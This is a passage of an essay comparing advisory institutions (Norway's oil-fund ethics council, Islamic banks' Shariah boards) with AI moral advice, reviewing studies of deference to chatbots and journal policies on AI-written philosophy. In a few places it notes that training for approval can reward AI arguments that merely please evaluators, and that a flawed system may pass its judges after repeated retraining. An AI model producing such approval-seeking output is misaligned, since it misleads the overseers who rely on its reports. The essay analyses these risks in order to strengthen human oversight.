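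The review committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the proposals. The Council would stay independent and keep assessing companies, but the Bank alone would decide how to respond. It would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund could also invest in nuclear weapons makers based in the United States, Britain and France, the allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

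The public can comment on the government's proposal until 15 January 2027, and the government plans to put it to Parliament in the spring, according to Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi e apre alle armi*. The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, has said he will resign if Parliament adopts the changes. In ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026), he argues that the old model kept politics out of decisions about individual companies.

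The committee has a reasonable case for dividing the work. Whether a company contributes to abuses is a separate question from whether selling its shares or pressing its managers would do more good, and an investor may know more than an ethics council about the second. But the change would make disagreement between the Council and the Bank harder to see. Because the Council named the measure it wanted, outsiders can work out that the Bank departed from one recommendation in seven. If the Council only assessed risk, nobody could calculate that figure, even if the Bank kept publishing its exclusions and its reasons, as the committee proposes.

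The suspension also shows that advice can be hard to refuse even when it is not binding. The Bank could have kept its shares in Microsoft or Amazon whatever the Council said, but it would have had to explain in public why it treated those companies differently from Caterpillar. Politicians who feared what the Council would say stopped it from giving advice, but this did not show that its reasoning about Caterpillar was wrong.

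### Boards that bind the bank that pays them

Islamic law forbids charging interest, so instead of lending a customer the price of a car, an Islamic bank may buy the car and sell it to the customer at a higher price in instalments. Someone has to judge whether such a contract is a genuine sale or a loan in disguise. Most Islamic banks leave this to a Shariah supervisory board, usually of three or more scholars of Islamic commercial law.

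The industry's main standard-setting body is the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), in Bahrain. Under its governance standard, a board's rulings bind the bank. The bank's shareholders appoint the scholars, normally on the directors' recommendation, and the bank pays them.

A bank therefore can't reject a ruling, but it can choose the scholars who make it. Its managers want products that work like ordinary banks' products, because customers and investors like predictable returns. A scholar who often rejects products reduces the bank's business and may get fewer appointments. Critics call the search for an obliging scholar "fatwa shopping" (a fatwa is a scholar's ruling).

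A bank that could ask one board after another would probably get even a doubtful contract approved, just as a faulty AI system will probably pass its reserved judges if developers keep retraining it. Banks more often shop for approval in advance, by appointing scholars whose views they already know. This can work even when the scholars are honest, because the market can reward those who happen to be lenient, much as training for approval rewards arguments that happen to please. Someone using AI systems can shop for a favorable answer even more easily, by rewording the question or asking another model.

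Scholars also have reasons to be strict. Most presumably care about getting religious law right, and a bank gains nothing from a board whose approval its customers don't respect. The best-known scholars sit on dozens of boards each, so losing one client matters little to them. But this also means that a few people approve much of the market, so their mistakes spread across it.

### The verdict on Islamic bonds

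The main Islamic substitute for a bond is the sukuk, a certificate that makes its holder part-owner of an asset or business. In one common type, the investors and the company raising money are partners, who under Islamic law must share losses as well as profits.

In many of these bonds, the company removed the investors' risk by promising to buy them out at the original price. Suppose investors put $100 million into a property venture that was worth only $70 million five years later. Real partners would bear their share of the loss, but these investors would get their full $100 million back. In the meantime, their income usually followed an ordinary interest rate, and if profits fell short, the manager might lend them the difference. They were in nearly the same position as someone who had lent the company money at interest.

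Shariah boards had approved such bonds for years. In November 2007 Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a former Pakistani judge who chaired AAOIFI's board of scholars, estimated that about 85% of the Islamic bonds sold in the Gulf did not comply with Islamic law. In February 2008 AAOIFI ruled that a manager or partner may not promise to buy back the assets at their original price, though it may promise to pay their market value. A company that only rents the assets could still promise to buy them back at the original price. AAOIFI also told boards that, besides issuing rulings, they should read the contracts and follow how companies carried them out.

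The bonds hadn't changed, and nobody had discovered a new fact about them. Usmani was applying a rule about partnership that scholars already accepted, so his criticism was closer to finding a mistake in a proof than to proposing a new moral theory. The boards' defenders could answer that each contract was lawful on its own, and that the promise to buy was separate from the partnership. That answer is weak if the rule is meant to make partners share risk, because the contracts together removed that risk. Usmani wrote that boards had allowed some doubtful devices to help a young industry survive, and that the industry no longer needed them.

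New issues of Islamic bonds fell by more than half in 2008. The ruling was probably one cause, since companies moved away from partnership bonds towards ones based on leases. But the financial crisis was also hurting other bond markets, and nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to Usmani.

Investors who already held the bonds had relied on Shariah boards' approval. The companies kept paying these investors, and the new rule mainly affected new bonds. A devout investor could sell the bonds or give the profits to charity, but couldn't undo years of holding an investment that a leading authority now considered forbidden.

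Companies can also exploit a change of opinion. In 2017 Dana Gas, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that $700 million of its Islamic bonds were unlawful, saying that the interpretation of such instruments had developed. It wanted to stop paying and offered holders new bonds with lower returns. An English court ruled that Dana Gas's promise to buy back the assets behind the bonds was enforceable, and the company later settled.

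### Rejecting, appointing and changing course

| | Who may reject the advice | Who chooses and pays the adviser | What happens when the judgement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | The Secretary, who must publish reasons | The federal government | The department can rewrite its rules |
| Council on Ethics, before November 2025 | Norges Bank, in public | The finance ministry | The fund can buy the shares again |
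| Shariah board | Nobody at the bank | The bank | New products change, but old contracts run on |

A right to reject advice protects people from an adviser's mistakes only if the person deciding can recognise them. A secretary can also reject good advice because it is inconvenient. Having to publish reasons helps here, because outsiders can compare them with the adviser's. It also helps to know how often a client rejects advice. A client who never does may have an excellent adviser or may have stopped checking.

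The choice of adviser matters most when the client has to follow the advice. The Secretary could reject the commissioners' advice, so he had less need to pick compliant ones. A bank that must obey its Shariah board has a much stronger reason to pick a lenient one. In Norway, the Bank received the Council's advice but didn't appoint the Council, so it couldn't choose a more lenient one. The ministry and Parliament could still change the Council's instructions, and they did so when following its advice looked likely to become very expensive.

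Decisions were easiest to reverse in Norway. The Council reviewed every exclusion each year, and the fund readmitted 20 companies between 2015 and 2025. It could buy the shares back, though perhaps at a higher price. Nearly all of these reversals presumably happened because a company had changed its business, not because the Council had changed its moral views. Politicians were the ones who changed the moral criteria. They tightened the rule on nuclear weapons in 2021, and if they adopt the committee's proposal, arms makers that the fund has excluded on moral grounds could return in 2027.

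Reversing a ruling does more damage when other people have signed long contracts based on it. This gives an adviser a reason to leave an old mistake uncorrected, especially when many people rely on it. Applying a new ruling only to new contracts reduces the damage and makes it easier to admit an error.

Malaysia has made it harder for banks to shop for lenient Shariah boards. A council of scholars at its central bank issues rulings that override those of the banks' own boards and bind the courts, so a bank gains less from having a lenient board. A scholar may also serve only one Islamic bank at a time. But if the central council makes a mistake, all the country's Islamic banks follow it. Malaysian scholars have approved some sales of debt that most Gulf scholars reject, so at least one side has been giving many thousands of customers bad advice.

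## Treating AI philosophy as advice

A government can call an AI system's reports advice and keep every decision for itself, instead of giving the system the powers of a Shariah board. But the reports are advice only if the people who decide understand the reasons in them, can reject their conclusions, and take responsibility for what they do. A minister who restricts shrimp farming on an AI system's advice should be able to explain the restriction to a farmer in their own words.

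### Accepting a conclusion without its reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished taking advice from accepting an authority. Someone who takes advice weighs it along with everything else they know, while someone who accepts an authority lets its directive replace their own weighing, as two people do when they agree to be bound by an arbitrator. Raz thought this could be rational. He held that an authority is normally legitimate for people if following its directives will help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than trying to work out those reasons themselves.

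Suppose a minister answers 60% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly and an AI adviser answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 44% of questions, and the adviser is right in 73% of those cases. A minister who always follows the adviser is right 80% of the time, and one who overrules it whenever they disagree is right 60% of the time. So the power to reject advice improves decisions only if the minister can tell which advice is mistaken.

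Sarah McGrath has argued in her work on moral deference that people can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but can assess a moral expert's record only by making moral judgements of their own. She also pointed out that pure moral deference seems odd. Hardly anyone objects to a person who believes that a train leaves at noon because a friend said so, but it is stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so, with no idea why.

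Alison Hills explains the oddness by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she accepts that a person might learn a moral truth by taking someone else's word for it. But a person who understands why something is wrong can also explain it and work out what follows in similar cases. Hills thinks acting well requires this understanding, so people have good reason not to just defer to others.

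Her account suggests a practical test of whether a report is serving as advice. An overseer could ask officials who accepted its argument about shrimp what the same argument implies about crabs, or about an animal whose nerves work differently. If they have to ask the AI system, they have accepted the report's conclusion without understanding it.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch considers someone who must decide whether to support a war and has good evidence that a friend judges such questions more reliably. Enoch argues that this person should defer to the friend, because insisting on working it out alone would expose others to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of the person's own moral achievement.

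Enoch has the better argument when a decision mainly affects others, as government decisions do. Shrimp, if they can suffer, gain nothing from a minister's moral understanding. But his argument depends on evidence that the adviser is more reliable, which McGrath argues is hard to get, though sometimes very little is enough. In the earlier example of stunning shrimp before slaughter, the rule was worth its cost if the chance that shrimp suffer was above 20%. Suppose a government puts that chance at 15% and consults an AI adviser that has a 60% chance of concluding that shrimp suffer if they do, and a 40% chance if they don't. If the adviser concludes that they suffer, the chance rises to 21%, just enough to justify the rule. The government can reasonably act on the adviser's word alone, because the rule is cheap and easy to repeal. An irreversible policy would need far better evidence of reliability,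 or reasons that people could assess for themselves.

### What chatbots' moral advice does to people

These arguments assume that people know whether they are deferring, but an early experiment with ChatGPT suggests that they often don't. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the chatbot several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone causes the death of another.

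Participants' judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said the advice had not affected them, but the judgements they said they would have made without it still leaned towards it. A minister who sincerely says "I read the report and made up my own mind" may be making the same mistake.

The chatbot in that study is long out of date, and later models may well be more consistent. Consistency would stop one user from getting opposite advice on different days, but it would also push all users in the same direction.

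*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, tested whether people follow the reasons or only the recommendation. People followed advice that came with an argument no more readily than advice without one, even when they believed it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, publishing an AI system's reasons won't by itself make people use them. However, a trolley problem in a survey is artificial, since respondents won't have to defend their answers later.

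People also think well of AI advice when they read it at length. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with replies from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Appiah was writing for newspaper readers, who may want wit or a surprising angle more than a complete answer. The ratings also measure approval, which developers train models to win. Still, they show that an official who preferred an AI system's advice to a philosopher's would not be unusual.

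### Warnings, opposing arguments and thinking first

The easiest precaution is to tell people that a text came from an AI system. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages changed support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

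More pointed warnings can make people rely less on AI advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) had 400 people answer questions by themselves, including some from a law-school admission test of logical reasoning, then read a language model's advice and answer again. The study tested a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting of uncertain passages, and a version of the advice that left the answer implicit. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at telling which advice to follow. In the example of the minister and adviser above, a warning that led the minister to ignore a randomly chosen quarter of the advice would reduce correct decisions from 80% to 75%.

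Another approach is to show the reader the case for each side. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with a model's help. When the model explained only its own verdict, people relied on it too much where it was wrong. This over-reliance fell when the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, but people were still no more accurate than those using a search engine. In ethics, two good opposing arguments would leave the decision to the reader, as advice should, but wouldn't necessarily improve it.

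Some evidence also supports asking people to commit to an answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. It compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people stop and think, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. An office that lets its staff choose their own software would probably drop those designs.

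All three experiments on reliance used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell justified trust from over-reliance. Nobody can tell them apart for a question about shrimp. Writing down an initial judgement would still help, because it would show afterwards how far the advice had moved someone. The participants who said ChatGPT hadn't influenced them had no such record.

### Whether authorship is evidence

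Philosophers now face these questions in their own journals. Max Noichl of Utrecht University, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), estimates that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran a detection program on 11,957 papers, set to wrongly flag 1% of those from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. At that setting, about one in 12 flagged papers would be a false alarm. The program can't reliably separate papers that AI wrote from those it only edited or translated, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reasoning came from AI.

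Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* that journals should reject AI-written submissions. Who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, but readers have limited time and can't fully assess every argument outside their speciality. Knowing that an expert chose the words gives them a reason to think the text deserves attention. An author who only approves an AI system's draft gives them a weaker reason, because agreeing with a text while reading it takes much less thought than writing it.

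The earlier example of a weak reviewer supports him, because that reviewer's approval meant much less when fewer submissions were sound. So if AI-written papers are sound less often than experts' papers, the same favourable review should count for less when an AI wrote the paper.

Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author's nature hardly matters. He is right if the journal's reviewers are reliable enough. In the same example, the stricter reviewer's approval remained good evidence even when few submissions were sound, so the author still mattered, but much less. Nobody can say whether philosophy's reviewers are that reliable.

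Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, because an AI system had found it. He thought a convincing AI solution to the problem of consciousness would deserve the same interest. Another commenter, Kris Rhodes, answered that before reading it, people know only that a computer claims to have a solution. Mathematicians can check the claim formally, whereas philosophers would need weeks to think about it. Even in mathematics, readers want more than correctness. Kenny Easwaran said someone working on proofs at OpenAI had told him that, of about 1,000 AI-written papers, several dozen seemed to solve open problems that people cared about, but only about 10 were worth reading.

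Before AI, one anonymous commenter had assumed that a difficult passage would make sense to a reader who worked at it. With AI-written text, the commenter could no longer tell whether the effort would be rewarded. Trust that it would be used to make difficult philosophy worth checking, and good prose no longer restores that trust. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said that AI makes articles sound better although "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

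### Rules at the journals

The most detailed policy is that of *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces its main rules:

- An AI system can't be an author or co-author, because it can't take responsibility for the paper's claims, arguments and sources.
- Authors must disclose any AI-generated content and how they produced it. They may also have to find the human who first made an objection that an AI system suggested.
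- Other things being equal, the editors prefer ideas that originated with the author.
- Reviewers must form their own opinion from their own reading, and may not rely even partly on an AI summary.

Douglas Portmore, the editor, explained in the comments that authors may use ChatGPT to edit their own clumsy sentences without being dishonest. The rule for reviewers requires them to form their own judgement first, a practice that reduced over-reliance in the experiment on meals. But the editors have little way of knowing whether anyone obeys these rules. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cited a study of 75,000 academic papers, of which only 76 disclosed AI assistance.

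Eli Alshanetsky objected that, without a public way to verify authorship, a ban on AI writing depends on pledges and on editors' hunches about style. In the discussion of Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026), a commenter added that a pledge from a stranger carries no weight. The author whom the commenter was addressing agreed that disclosure rules may strengthen the advantage of well-known scholars. Journals review papers anonymously to prevent that advantage, so a rule meant to protect the quality of evidence could weaken the protection that anonymous review provides.

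In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom attacks the preference for human work more directly. He compares authors who could improve a paper with AI but refuse to researchers who knowingly choose the second-best statistical test. To define "better", he imagines experts comparing the two versions without knowing which is which. This comparison measures evaluator approval, so it would work well for a paper whose flaws experts can see. But if AI help mainly makes hidden flaws more attractive, the experts would prefer the worse paper.

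*Philosophy & Public Affairs* tried the opposite policy for a few weeks. In the summer of 2026 it knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. Goldstein says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked like a heavy-handed supervisor with a doctoral student. The editor told Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, that Goldstein is the only listed author because the publisher doesn't allow AI authors. Goldstein says he aims to discover new and important truths. His post about the article drew more than 340 comments, some delighted and some furious.

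The journal then banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes an associate editor, Seth Lazar, on the reasons. He says that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to show who is talented. This reason would apply even if every AI-written paper were excellent, so the ban is not a judgement about whether referees can check such papers.

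### A human sponsor for each paper

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should judge papers by their excellence, not by who or what wrote them. They imagine Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep and tells the journal how he wrote it. They suspect most readers would want the journal to publish it.

To keep people involved, they propose that at least one human sponsor each AI paper. In their example, two logicians ask an AI system to survey a large literature, then review the manuscript, check its citations and send it to a journal as an AI submission. The logicians vouch for the paper's quality, so if it is bad, critics can blame them as well as the editors. Journals would also limit the number of AI papers, perhaps by allowing each philosopher to sponsor only one a year or by requiring three sponsors for each paper.

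Sponsorship deals with responsibility better than a ban that people can secretly ignore, because it gives honest users a legitimate route. It also makes a sponsor's approval scarce, and therefore more valuable. Its weakness is that vouching for the truth of a premise is no easier for a sponsor than for a referee, though a sponsor can check citations with some tedious work. Schwitzgebel's warning about nodding along applies to both sponsors and referees.

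A strict limit could even make hidden faults more common, because a sponsor with one submission a year has a strong reason to generate 100 papers and send the one that looks best. As with the shrimp essays, that choice favours papers with faults that appeal to readers. Journals that adopt sponsorship should therefore ask how many drafts the sponsor rejected. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (Loi, 2025) goes further and proposes a venue where authors must document their use of AI. Loi wrote the proposal with AI and included an appendix on how to reproduce the process.

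Peter Singer, who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, also doubts the case for exclusion. In *why reject the best?*, he asks what a journal would lose by publishing an AI-written article that met rigorous standards and disclosed its origin. A journal may lose nothing by publishing one such article, but if it receives thousands of AI-written submissions, its standards become harder to maintain, because referees have to read more papers and authors can select for whatever the referees like.

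*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that editors from many leading journals will discuss a common policy at a conference in New York in April 2027. Easwaran doubts that such a diverse profession can or should agree on one, and would prefer that groups within it try different rules. This would at least let philosophers compare the results.

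### The AI Philosophy Competition

Philosophers will soon have more evidence about how highly experts rate AI-written philosophy. The AI Philosophy Competition accepted essays until 31 October 2026. Each entrant could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, which had to be written mostly by an AI system. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, and the first prize is $3,000. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

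Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* describes the judges as good but notes that many work in technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong winning entry in formal epistemology, which applies logic and probability to questions about knowledge, would be little evidence of AI's ability in ethics.

The competition also measures what experts admire, with no answer key to check the essays against. Entrants chose what to submit and judges will choose among the entries, so if judges praise the winner, that will show that AI can produce philosophy that impresses them at least once in many attempts. Entrants had to report how they produced each essay, and a further $5,000 is available for creative methods. Those reports could be more useful than the ranking. If the best essays came from people who rejected hundreds of drafts and rewrote the premises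 themselves, readers would know how much of the judgement was still human.

### Asking for a map instead of an answer

People are less likely to defer to an AI system that doesn't give them a conclusion. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros recommend tools that help philosophers reason, and set aside machines that would do philosophy themselves. Such tools could find relevant papers, put arguments into logical form, or show how a view about language bears on a view about ethics. A philosopher could also ask one how a follower of Plato would object to a paper.

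In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl built a small version of one such tool. He had language models read 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI and list the positions each one discussed. For each position, the models scored the author's stance from −1 (opposed) to 1 (supportive) and copied the passage that showed it. The resulting map of 6,059 positions showed defenders and critics of the same argument as separate groups.

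A map of philosophical positions that includes passages copied from its sources is easier to check than an argument. A reader who doubts that an author rejects some position can read the copied passage in a minute, without deciding whether the author is right. The map can still mislead by omitting a position, because the reader then has no passage to check. Models also tend to treat the same points as important, so consulting a second model might not reveal the gap. Someone deciding about shrimp farming would learn from the map which premises people dispute, but would still have to decide which to accept.

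### How advice turns into a verdict

A decision-maker can keep the right to reject advice but gradually lose the ability to do so, most obviously when there is too much advice to examine. Lazar, launching a conference series described in Weinberg (2026), in *New*, observed that AI systems can now write a superficially plausible philosophy paper at the first attempt. Suppose a ministry receives 200 AI recommendations a month and its staff can examine 10 properly. The other 190 take effect unexamined, even if the ministry still calls them advice.

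The staff can still learn something if they choose the 10 at random. If 5% of the recommendations have a visible fault, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one in a month and a 95% chance within six months. If they check only the recommendations that look doubtful, they will miss the well-written mistakes. Random checks also mean that people don't choose what to read based on the system's own summary, though they can't reveal faults that nobody recognises.

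An AI system that negotiates prices or answers patients' questions may act on a moral judgement within a second, before anyone can examine it. A supervisor who reads the record a week later can only change future judgements. In such cases people have to choose the rules the system follows beforehand. They can treat its views on those rules as advice, but not its individual actions.

Repeated acceptance makes each new recommendation harder to refuse. After approving 50 reports in a row without visible trouble, an official will probably read the next one less carefully, even though a false moral premise would not have caused visible trouble. Later reports also use earlier conclusions as premises. If a report relies on five accepted conclusions that are each 90% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. An official who rejects the new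 report may have to reopen several old decisions and explain why the ministry made them. Listing the earlier conclusions that each report assumes would at least let officials see this dependence.

Finally, rejecting advice requires having something else to act on. Leiter Reports (2026) criticises philosophers at well-staffed universities who prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT" when they could talk to dozens of colleagues. It also objects to replacing graduate students' paid research work, which helps train them as the next generation of experts. A ministry that dismissed its human advisers could still refuse an AI system's recommendation about shrimp, but its only source of an alternative might be another AI system trained on much the same text.

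A ministry can avoid this by paying a few people to answer some of the questions before they see the AI system's report. That would preserve their skill and show how often the report changes their minds. The expense will be hardest to defend when nobody has rejected the system's advice for years.
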